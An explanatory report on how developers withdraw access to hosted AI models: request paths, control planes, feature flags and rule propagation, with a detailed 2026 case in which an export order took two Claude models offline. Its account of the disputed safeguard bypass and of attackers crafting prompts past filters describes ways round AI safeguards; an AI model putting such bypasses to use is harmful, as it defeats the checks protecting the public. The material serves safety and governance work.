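# Restricting access to deployed AI models quickly and selectively

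## How access to a hosted AI model is granted and withdrawn

A hosted AI model runs on servers controlled by its developer or by a cloud company working with the developer. Users don't have a copy of the model. They send it text, images or files over the internet, either through a chat app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model, and they receive the answer the same way. Because each use is a new request, the company can refuse any of them, and it routinely does so for reasons such as unpaid bills. Occasionally it has to withdraw a model from one customer, one country or one kind of use within minutes or hours, because the model has proved dangerous there or because a government has ordered it.

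*Selective revocation* means withdrawing access to a deployed model from some users, places, uses or endpoints while others keep it. An endpoint is an address where a service accepts requests, and one model often has several. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) uses a wider term, *deployment correction*, for any restriction that a developer places on a model after release, from banning one account to shutting the model down for everybody.

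### One request, from key to answer

Suppose a clinic software firm's program asks a Claude model to summarize a letter. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes the errors the program might get back. Together, these errors show fairly well the *request path*, the chain of systems a request passes through before the model answers. The order below is simplified, since a real service may run some checks at the same time or more than once.

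The firm's account comes with an API key, a long secret string that its program attaches to every request. The request first reaches the gateway, the outer layer of servers that receives traffic. The network company Cloudflare runs part of this layer for Anthropic and rejects oversized requests (error 413) before they reach Anthropic's own API servers, according to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*. The key is checked next. A malformed, revoked or expired key produces error 401, a billing problem produces 402, and sending too much too quickly produces 429.

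After confirming that a key is valid, the host checks the request against its rules. These rules act on *attributes*, which are recorded facts about a request or user, such as organisation, country or endpoint. The host returns error 403 if the key lacks permission for the requested model or file, and 404 if the model or file does not exist. Anthropic's software kit for developers automatically retries rate-limit and server errors, so if a host reports a ban as a rate limit, the kit will by default send the same request two more times.

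The first step that examines a request's content is the *safety classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it judges dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a block returns a successful response rather than an error, with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a policy area, such as cyber or biology. Software that checks only for error codes could mistake the empty reply for an answer.

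The router then picks the model and the group of servers. If the classifier has refused the request, and the customer has set this up, the request can go to a less capable *fallback model* instead. Routers can also fail. InfoQ (2025) covered Anthropic's account of three overlapping bugs from that summer. One was a routing error that affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in its worst hour. Another was a bad setting on one type of server, which corrupted output only there. Anthropic runs many copies of Claude on several makes of chip, so a restriction that operators apply at the model servers has to reach every group of them.

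Operators can stop the model from running on the model server. Errors at this stage (500 for an internal fault, 504 for a timeout, 529 for overload) usually result from technical problems rather than a decision to restrict access, but the clinic gets no summary in either case. If all goes well, the answer streams back in pieces as the model writes it. The classifier can still cut the stream partway through. Anthropic tells customers to discard the partial text when this happens, but it cannot take back what it has already sent, so more of an answer can get out here than at any other refusal point.

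### The control plane

The systems that serve requests, called the *data plane*, apply rules on who may use what. A separate set of systems, the *control plane*, stores and distributes those rules. AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, traces both terms to network routers, where the control plane creates rules for moving packets and sends them to the data plane, which moves the packets. When Anthropic cancels a key, the change is made in the control plane, and the data plane returns a 401 error for requests using that key once the update arrives.

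In *Control Planes vs Data Planes*, AWS engineer Brooker (2019) distinguishes control planes from data planes by when they have to work. The data plane must be up for every request. The control plane must be up only when there is something to change, and it can be down for a while before customers notice. This is a problem for revocation, because someone may first discover the outage while trying to cut off an attacker.

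AWS's *Static stability* describes how AWS builds its services to carry on in their existing state. If the control plane fails, the data plane keeps working with the rules it already has. This helps a customer whose website must stay up, but it also means that a new restriction may not arrive during such a failure, while the old permissions go on working. AWS considers control planes statistically more likely to fail than data planes because they have more moving parts, so a host that wants to withdraw access quickly depends on the less reliable part of its system.

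Brooker adds that real systems often have several control planes, each for a different aspect of behaviour, and that these sometimes consist of people and procedures rather than software. A host may therefore have to change its key records, access rules and routing separately to remove one customer completely, and a person may have to approve each change.

### Why released weights are out of reach

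The host can grant and withdraw access because it keeps the *weights*, the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without going through the developer's gateway. *Open-weight* models are models whose weights the developer has made available for download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that the developer of an open-weight model can neither revoke access nor monitor use, whereas the developer of a hosted model can revoke API access, update filters or shut the model down entirely.

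The developer of an open-weight model can delete the official download page, but as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, determined people can still find copies that others have stored or rehosted. Fixes are also harder to deliver, because the developer relies on users to install them, whereas a host can roll out a fix to every user at once.

A restriction trained into a model as refusals does not reliably stay with it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to govern AI while it is running, concludes that fine-tuning (further training on new data) removes the safeguards within the model. Controls on the platform around the model can survive fine-tuning, but they don't apply to a downloaded copy. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open-source models from their framework and call its restrictions "largely unenforceable" for such models. They also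 warn developers to be careful about partners who hold a model's weights. In that case somebody still controls access, but it may not be the developer.

### Five kinds of deployment correction

For models that stay hosted, O'Brien and colleagues sort the options into five categories, alongside a four-part process for responding to incidents.

| Category | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
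| User-based restrictions | Blocks particular people or groups, or serves only an approved list | Blocking the internet addresses of past abusers |
| Access frequency limits | Caps prompts, calls to other software, end users or applications | Allowing fewer prompts per hour |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Removes or weakens something the model can do | Google's pause on Gemini's images of people, February 2024 |
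| Use case restrictions | Forbids or prevents certain applications | Banning use in self-driving cars |
| Shutdown | Withdraws the model from everybody | Microsoft's chatbot Tay, gone within 16 hours |

The Gemini case comes from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which treats it as comparatively minor. It is still a useful example because Google switched off one feature after a problem with the content it generated, and did not have to withdraw the model.

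The categories can be combined. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly prompt limit, and users discover that AI agents that used to stall now run well enough to support a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers already on an approved list, such as emergency services. This user-based exemption from the frequency limit spares the people whom an interruption would hurt most.

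In a second, contrasting scenario, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that get past a company's filters faster than it can patch them. The company considers keeping access open for approved customers, but removes the model entirely because the attackers could break into approved accounts and continue. I/O filters and approved lists are limited by how well the company can verify that the person using an account is the customer it approved.

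This taxonomy has no separate category for region or endpoint. The closest it comes to region is under user-based restrictions, where O'Brien and colleagues mention blocking by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and roughly indicates its location. Ansari, writing three years later, does have a separate category, "jurisdiction-bounded inference", and finds it offered by all four providers in the survey. The category includes both Anthropic's setting for keeping processing inside the United States and OpenAI's list of countries where customers can use its services. Only a rule like OpenAI's cuts off access. A company might well want to close one endpoint and leave the rest open, for instance when a safeguard turns out to be missing in the chat app but present in the API.

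### Measuring speed and aim

Two things decide whether a restriction has worked: how long it took, and whom it hit. *Time to restrict* runs from the first signal of a problem to the last request that the host should have refused but served. It has five parts:

time to restrict = detection + decision + spread of the rule + expiry of old permissions + work in progress

Detection lasts from the first signal, such as an outside researcher's email, until someone who can act understands it. Decision lasts until people or automatic triggers choose a restriction. The rule then has to spread from the control plane to every server that applies it. Some servers will keep using permissions they checked earlier until those permissions expire. Requests accepted just before the rule took effect may also still be running.

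In a hypothetical case where detection takes 30 minutes, decision 45, spread 2, expiry of stored decisions 5 and work in progress 10, the total is 92 minutes, and a company that made its rules spread instantly would save 2 of them. The last two terms are easy to forget. Anthropic's software kit checks that an ordinary non-streaming request should not run past 10 minutes, and batch jobs do not need an open connection. After a classifier sends a conversation to a fallback model, Anthropic's system remembers that choice for about an hour. This stored decision is the cautious one, but a stored decision to *allow* something would persist in the same way. The sum also leaves out the time before the first signal, which could be months if the misuse is hard to notice.

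Two terms from research on internet censorship describe how accurately a restriction is aimed. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) defines overblocking as false positives, targets that a censor blocks unintentionally, and underblocking as false negatives, targets that it misses. For AI models, *over-blocking* means cutting off people the restriction was not meant for, and *under-blocking* means missing people it was meant for. Over-blocking can be measured as the share of everyone outside the target group who lose access, and under-blocking as the share of the target group who keep it.

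A low error rate can be misleading because target groups are usually small. If 1,000 of a million users are targets, and a rule misclassifies 1% of them and 1% of everyone else, it cuts off 990 targets and 9,990 other users.

Real figures are scarce and usually partial. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a later update cut the number of biology requests that fell back to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing. This suggests over-blocking had been very heavy, but it doesn't give the rate of over-blocking, because the fallbacks include requests that the classifier was right to stop. Anthropic gave no matching number for dangerous requests that got through.

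### The cost of switching everything off

Shutdown is the simplest restriction to target. On the systems it reaches, it blocks everyone who should be blocked, but it also blocks everyone else. In June 2026, a US order barred foreign nationals from using two Claude models. Anthropic suspended both models for all users because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

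O'Brien and colleagues expect a shutdown to do more downstream damage than a targeted restriction. They think a shutdown could cause serious economic harm or deaths in some industries by breaking applications that customers have built on the model. The developer also loses customers to competitors, who may be less careful. A company that foresees these harms has reason to wait for more evidence before deciding, which lengthens its total response time.

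Microsoft withdrew Tay within 16 hours of its release because it had begun to produce toxic messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which made up facts, within three days. Hardly anyone had come to depend on either model, so these cases are a poor guide to how readily companies will withdraw widely used ones. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to act as models are built into more products and put to more sensitive uses, and this worry seems justified. Narrower restrictions make it easier to act early, on weaker evidence.

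However, a company needs information about users to restrict access selectively. Paying customers are fairly easy to identify and group, unlike the people who use those customers' apps. O'Brien and colleagues think that restricting these people's access selectively may require identity checks and data-sharing agreements, which a company would have to set up well before it needs them.

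## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline for everyone

Anthropic had no such checks in June 2026, when an order barred foreigners from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company switched off both models for everyone the same evening, and Fable 5 stayed off for almost 19 days. Many of the people involved talked to reporters, so we can see fairly precisely which restrictions Anthropic could apply at short notice and which it couldn't.

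### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

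On Friday the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the bypass or withdraw the models. Accounts differ on how much notice it gave. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an Anthropic source as saying that the company was given 90 minutes in a call at 1 pm Eastern. *White House orders Anthropic to take down AI model Fable*, by Duncan, De Vynck and colleagues, reports the same deadline from two people familiar with the discussions. But an official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that day trying to get the model withdrawn. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes three calls between officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It cites a person close to the company who said that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and reached him by phone within an hour and a quarter. The 90-minute deadline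 was therefore for a voluntary withdrawal, and it passed well before any legal order arrived.

The order came at 5:21 pm and took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an *is-informed letter*, which the US Commerce Department can use to immediately impose an export licence requirement on a single company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text published by Bloomberg (2026). The letter also covered "deemed exports", meaning releases of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports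 that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply.

At 8:50 pm Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page, in *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26 pm Amazon's cloud business posted a notice, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), saying Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm, according to Axios. That was roughly four hours and 40 minutes after the letter. It isn't clear how much of that time was spent reading the letter and deciding what to do, and how much on engineering. For officials who thought the model dangerous, the delay began by Thursday at the latest, so restricting access took about a day or more, most of it spent on argument.

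### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply it to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), left Fable 5 under the original restriction. The list included more than 100 US institutions, among them major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

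Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30 but kept the right to bring back the licence requirement. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

Fable 5 was available again on Anthropic's own products (the Claude Platform, Claude.ai, Claude Code and Claude Cowork) by 3:30 pm on July 1, according to 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable*. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had the model back the same day. On June 30, Anthropic had said it would restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible", but gave no date.

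Some websites wrongly claimed that Fable 5 had returned around June 18 or 19, in some versions with nationality checks. On June 22, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) withdrew its own report of the return, noting that Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended. Five days later, Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) said Fable 5 had been offline for 15 days.

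### The disputed bypass

Nobody seems to deny that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have stopped, but people disagree about how much this mattered.

Officials saw the workaround as a way to reach a more dangerous underlying model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found it, and that it gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told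 a House committee that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

According to Anthropic, the technique amounts to little more than giving the model a particular codebase and telling it to fix the bugs. On June 12 the company said that this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. By then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic classed the bypass as minor because it reached only tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous but that the safeguards block as a precaution.

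Two outside security experts broadly agreed. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who said it showed prompts designed to support defensive work. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

Anthropic's comparison with other models is the most specific technical evidence either side has offered in public. It makes this bypass look fairly harmless, but it doesn't rule out that a better one could unlock more of the underlying model's abilities. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also suspected that no company could yet prevent every jailbreak, and argued that recalling models over narrow ones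 would halt nearly all new releases.

Kessler told Congress that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is responsible for the Commerce Department's assessment work. Anthropic says that researchers from the same centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, but they leave it unclear what the centre advised before the order went out.

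The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Amodei had said the jailbreak was not a serious risk and had refused to fix it. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused, and that officials had given it no details in the first call. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable 5's release. In the same article, an administration official complained that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

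Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the order also came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Barring foreigners would not have stopped Americans from using the jailbreak, and if the concern was one suspect organisation, Anthropic could have removed that organisation alone. Anthropic eventually dealt with the jailbreak by training a new safety classifier to block it.

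### What Anthropic could switch

During these weeks, and shortly before them, Anthropic faced several kinds of restriction, which depended on different attributes.

| Restriction | Attribute needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one telecoms company from Mythos, before the June order | Organisation | Anthropic complied quickly |
| Keep both models from foreigners, and from anybody abroad | Nationality and location | Anthropic could not check nationality |
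| Withdraw both models from everybody | Model | Complete by about 10 pm on June 12 |
| Return Mythos 5 to approved organisations | Organisation | In place by June 30 |
| Return Fable 5 on Anthropic's own products before the big clouds | Endpoint | In place on July 1 |

Withdrawing individual models worked well. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across every version of Copilot the same day, and told users that Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and all its other Claude models were unaffected. Anthropic could also treat its two new models separately despite their common core, restoring Mythos 5 for some customers while Fable 5 stayed off. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but its users were organisations that both Anthropic and the government could list by name, which helps explain why it returned first.

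Some weeks before the order, the government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly. But Mythos had at most a couple of hundred customer organisations, whereas Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5.

Once complete, the shutdown had almost no under-blocking, but its over-blocking was total because every American using the models in the United States also lost access. The June 26 letter reduced over-blocking for Mythos 5 by exempting approved organisations' foreign employees. Anthropic then needed to know only which organisation an account belonged to, not the user's nationality.

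### Could Americans have kept access?

Albergotti wrote that Anthropic "chose" to remove the models completely. The letter did not require complete removal, but it is unclear whether the company had a workable alternative.

According to the Harvard Law Review, the letter restricted the models by both territory and citizenship, so a French engineer in Boston was barred from using them, just like one in Lyon. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough to comply.

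Anthropic already had an identity check. Its help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, says the check typically takes under five minutes, requires a government photo ID and sometimes a selfie, and applies to "a few use cases". The check accepts driver's licences, but most states' licences don't show citizenship, and foreigners in the US on a visa can get one, as Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* points out. It also accepts passports, so Anthropic could in principle have closed Fable 5 to everybody and then readmitted people who showed a US passport and connected from inside the country, though Americans without passports would have had to wait.

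That might have worked for individuals using the chat app. It would have done much less for businesses, where one API key can serve a whole engineering team or a product with thousands of users. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said that technology and security firms depend on "global talent" and that a broad restriction could fracture their teams. The order would have been difficult for these firms too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

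A service limited to verified organisations had the same difficulty. Anthropic knew who its Mythos partners were, but on June 12 the letter did not exempt their foreign staff. Each partner would have had to promise that only Americans in the United States would use the model, and to set up its own controls to ensure this. Anthropic would also have had to run the service without giving its own foreign employees access to the model, and Axios reported that many of its foreign-born workers needed that access.

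The penalties also made a shutdown the safer choice. Anthropic risked prosecution for every foreigner it failed to block, but the government would not penalize it for cutting off Americans by mistake.

Anthropic almost certainly could not have offered a US-only service on the evening of June 12, but this is less certain for the following two and a half weeks. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, argued on June 20 that restoring access for US customers was "the simpler half" of the dispute and could go ahead separately. A passport check for individuals, or a service for a few organisations with their own good controls, looks feasible in that time. There is no sign that Anthropic tried either, perhaps because it hoped to restore both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI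 developers to consider whether they need controls to evaluate users' nationality.

### Effects on customers and security defenders

Axios reported that developers' automated work stopped mid-task when Fable 5 went offline, and that companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Some customers used the model through another company's service and depended on that company for an explanation. One such company was Netlify, which hosts websites. Its notice, *AI Gateway* (2026), told customers that their requests to Fable 5 were failing. It was posted at 4:25 am Eastern on June 13, more than six hours after the cut-off. Netlify marked the incident resolved two days later, although the model was still offline.

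Anthropic had promised subscribers to several paid plans Fable 5 at no extra cost until June 22, but they got about four days of it. After the model returned, the company let subscribers to most of its paid plans use up to half their weekly usage limits on Fable 5 through July 7, and charged for it separately after that. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that one customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government.

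Security defenders objected loudest. Stamos organised an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. It had more than 80 signatures when Reuters reported on it and nearly 150 by June 16. The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from people who find and fix software flaws. Gloster said that many companies had been using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that the halt left them less time to prepare before attackers caught up. This worry is reasonable but remains a prediction, since neither the letter nor the interviews identify a flaw that went unpatched, or an attack that succeeded, because the models were offline. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, didn't oppose restrictions in principle. He thought that access to Mythos shouldn't necessarily be restricted yet, but that this could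 change as models became able to do more serious harm.

The episode damaged foreign confidence in American models. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

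## Feature flags: changing the rules for live requests

Anthropic could bring Mythos 5 back for approved organisations while Fable 5 stayed off for everyone. Software companies often make selective changes like this with a *feature flag*, a rule that turns a behaviour on or off for chosen requests and that staff can change without releasing new software. Most flags have nothing to do with safety. Tang and colleagues' *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2015) describes how Facebook's engineers used them to show a new feature to 1% of users, then 10%, then everybody. Flags can also withdraw a feature from everybody or from one small group.

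### How a server evaluates a flag

When a request comes in, the server calls the flag software with the flag's name, a default value and the request's attributes. These attributes might include the account's ID, its country and the endpoint that received the request. OpenFeature's *Flag Evaluation API*, an open standard for flag software, defines this form of call.

The flag software then works through a list of rules in order. Each rule has conditions and a result. In a sample rule from Cloudflare's *Percentage rollouts*, the condition is that the customer is on the "enterprise" plan. A request that meets a rule's conditions gets that rule's result. Otherwise the software tries the next rule, and a request that matches none of them gets the flag's default. Results can be text as well as yes or no, so an AI company's flag could return "allow", "refuse" or the name of a fallback model for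 the router to use.

In 2015, Facebook's version, Gatekeeper, had hundreds of types of condition, including country, device and number of friends, and engineers had combined them into tens of thousands of flags. Its billions of checks per second used a significant share of the processing power of Facebook's front-end servers. The share would probably be smaller for an AI company, because running a large model takes far more computing power than serving a web page. The checks needn't slow users down either. Cloudflare looks up settings in a database called Quicksilver for every request that reaches its network, and 90% of lookups take less than a millisecond.

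### Removing one tool from one group

Suppose an AI company learns that people in Norway are using throwaway accounts to misuse the code-execution tool in its chat app, which lets the model run programs. The company wants to take the tool away from unverified accounts there and change nothing else. One rule is enough:

```
Flag: code-execution
Rule 1:   endpoint = chat app AND country = Norway AND verified = no  ->  refuse
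Default:  allow
```

The flag covers only this tool, so the affected users can still talk to the model. If 60% of the tool's requests come through the chat app, 1% come from Norway and 30% come from unverified accounts, and these shares are independent, the rule affects 0.18% of them (0.6 × 0.01 × 0.3).

The rule works only if the server has all three attributes. Datadog's *Evaluation Context* explains that flag software cannot match a rule that filters on a missing attribute. If the country lookup fails for a request from Oslo, rule 1 doesn't match, the request gets the default, and the user keeps the tool. The same happens if the company's records use the code "NO" and the rule uses "Norway".

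The company could instead list the people who keep the tool. Assuming that the chat app and the API are its only endpoints, the rules would be:

```
Flag: code-execution
Rule 1:   endpoint = API                                ->  allow
Rule 2:   verified = yes                                ->  allow
Rule 3:   country = any served country except Norway    ->  allow
Default:  refuse
```

The two versions give different results only when a request is missing an attribute that would have determined the outcome.

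| Request | Listing who loses the tool | Listing who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app, Norway, unverified | Refused | Refused |
| Chat app, Norway, verified | Allowed | Allowed |
| API, Norway, unverified | Allowed | Allowed |
| Chat app, Sweden, unverified | Allowed | Allowed |
| Chat app, country missing, unverified | Allowed | Refused |
| Chat app, Norway, verification missing | Allowed | Refused |

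When records are incomplete, the first version misses some requests it should block, and the second blocks some it should allow. The second is safer for a dangerous tool, but it can block many requests by mistake. If the company doesn't know the country for 2% of its unverified chat requests, and 1% come from Norway, the second version will refuse about twice as many requests by accident as on purpose. It would be worth measuring, before an emergency, how often each attribute is missing, because the better choice depends largely on that rate.

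### When rules conflict

Because only the first matching rule applies, an old rule higher in the list can override a new one. Suppose the product team had already put a rule at the top that gave beta testers the tool. An unverified beta tester in Norway would match that rule first and keep access. The company could reserve the top of the list for emergency refusals. A safer option is to keep these refusals in a separate flag and refuse any request that either flag refuses, so that edits to the product team's rules can't accidentally override them.

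Switching a flag off can also have unexpected results. Cloudflare's *Evaluation reasons* says that a disabled flag in its product returns its default value, whatever its rules are. An engineer in a hurry might disable the code-execution flag, thinking this would disable code execution. Under the first version of the Norwegian rule, that would give the tool back to the users the company had just cut off, while under the second it would remove the tool for all users everywhere.

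### Choosing a stable percentage of users

A flag can also apply to a fixed percentage of users. If the software picked at random for every request, a user could gain and lose a tool from one message to the next. Instead, it calculates a number from the user's ID and the flag's name:

```
bucket = hash(user ID + flag name) mod 100
the flag applies if bucket < percentage
```

A hash function turns text into a large number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. "Mod 100" means the remainder after dividing by 100. If a user's hash is 90,377,318, the remainder is 18, so a flag set to 10% doesn't apply to this user but a flag set to 30% does. If the company later raises the flag from 30% to 50%, everyone already included stays included, as Datadog's *Traffic splitting* points out. Every server gets the same answer without storing a list of users.

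Products differ in the details. GO Feature Flag's documentation gives nearly this formula, but divides by the sum of the percentages the operator has entered. An example in Spotify's *Feature Flags* uses 1,000 buckets, while LaunchDarkly's *Percentage rollouts* describes 100,000, which allows steps of a thousandth of a percent. Spotify and LaunchDarkly also add a *salt*, an extra piece of text specific to the flag. Including the flag's name or a salt prevents the same users from coming first in every rollout.

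Percentages do little to stop deliberate misuse. If a company blocks 90% of accounts this way, an attacker who can freely open new ones needs only 22 to have a 90% chance that at least one works. Percentages are more useful for restoring a tool gradually, or for testing a restriction on a few accounts before applying it to all the intended ones. For business customers, it makes sense to hash the organisation's ID rather than the user's, so that colleagues gain or lose the tool together.

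### Getting a new rule to every server

A rule has no effect until the servers have it. The simplest way to spread rules is *polling*, where each server fetches them at regular intervals. Qiu, Teng and colleagues describe a similar system at Airbnb in *Safeguarding Dynamic Configuration Changes at Scale*. A small program next to each service periodically fetches the settings and keeps a local copy.

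With polling, the worst case is a server that checked just before the rule changed. If there is a cache between the server and the central store, the server may also pick up an old copy just before that copy expires, so the two intervals add up. Cloudflare has cut the minimum cache time in one of its storage products from 60 seconds to 30, so a server that polls through this cache every 60 seconds could now be up to 90 seconds behind instead of 120.

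| Arrangement | Delay before a server has the new rule |
|---|---|
| Polling every 10 seconds | Up to 10 seconds |
| Polling every 60 seconds | Up to 60 seconds |
| Polling every 60 seconds through a 30-second cache | Up to 90 seconds |
| The same, with one failed poll | Up to 150 seconds |
| Central push, at Facebook's published 2015 speeds | Typically about 15 seconds |

These figures leave out the time to transfer the rules, which is short for small files. Polling more often shortens the delay but creates more traffic. A million servers polling once a minute make about 17,000 fetches per second, and polling every five seconds raises this to 200,000, nearly all of which return no changes.

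The alternative is *push*, where a central system sends out each change as it happens. In Facebook's 2015 system, a change first went through about 10 minutes of automated tests, which might start on 20 servers and then widen to thousands. Recording the change in the shared store then took about 5 seconds, another program took 5 seconds to pick it up, and it reached hundreds of thousands of servers on several continents about 4.5 seconds later. Spreading the change took only about 15 seconds of the more than 10 minutes, so a company that wanted to restrict something faster would have to start with the testing.

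Tang and colleagues' system did not guarantee that all servers received a change at the same time. So for a few seconds after a change, a user refused by one server may try again and reach another that still has the old rule.

Push systems can also get congested. Facebook's *Location-Aware Distribution* describes how the company outgrew its first design. Frequent updates to a 5 MB file could take tens of seconds to arrive. Because the system handled changes strictly in order, a few troublesome ones could delay the rest, presumably including a tiny emergency rule. In the replacement, servers pass files to each other. Facebook designed it to deliver changes in under 5 seconds, and each distributing machine can handle about 40,000 subscribers instead of 2,500.

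Meta makes more than 100,000 live configuration changes a day across millions of servers, according to *Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure*. Programs can receive an update within seconds, without restarting. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, a Meta engineer's account, notes that harmful changes can spread just as quickly and have caused large outages.

Phone apps pick up new settings much more slowly than servers do. *MobileConfig* (Guo, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) reports how quickly a new setting took effect in one of Meta's largest apps, which normally waits at least four hours between fetches of its settings while it is running. Four hours after the change, only 26% of the app's reads of the setting returned the new value, and after a day 85% did. Sending phones an emergency message raised these figures to 40% and 92%. Guo and colleagues inferred that forcing the app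 to restart would bring the figure close to 100% almost at once, but they didn't try this on real users because it would have been too disruptive.

An AI company should therefore enforce restrictions on its own servers. It can also hide a button in the app, but some people use very old versions (1% of installations of Meta's largest Android app were more than two and a half years old), and others will send requests without using the app.

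### When a server cannot read its rules

A server *fails open* if it allows requests when it cannot read its rules, and *fails closed* if it refuses them. Under the OpenFeature standard, a flag check must never crash the program that makes it. If anything goes wrong, the check returns the default value that the programmer wrote into the call. If that default is "allow" for the code-execution flag, the tool fails open. The programmer may have chosen it years ago without thinking about emergencies.

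This value is easy to confuse with the flag's own default, which applies when the rules load properly and none of them matches. Staff can change the flag's default in seconds, but they have to release new software to change the value in the call. The call also returns its own value if the flag name is misspelt.

Such failures can go unnoticed. OpenFeature advises against writing log messages during flag checks, because servers run so many checks that one missing flag could flood the logs. But a more detailed form of the flag check also returns a reason, which should show when there was an error. A company could count these errors to see how many requests were relying on its written-in defaults.

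On a new server, every check returns the default value given in the call until the server connects to a source of rules. A company that adds servers during a busy period could therefore briefly serve a tool it has withdrawn. OpenFeature recommends a function that makes the program wait until the rules are ready. Guo and colleagues report that Facebook's data-centre software also waits for its settings before it starts.

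Many companies avoid choosing between failing open and failing closed by letting servers keep using the last rules they received. Facebook's servers store a copy on disk and can use it even if every part of the distribution system fails. Airbnb's services do much the same. As with AWS's similar design, new restrictions may not arrive during a failure, so the delay has no upper limit.

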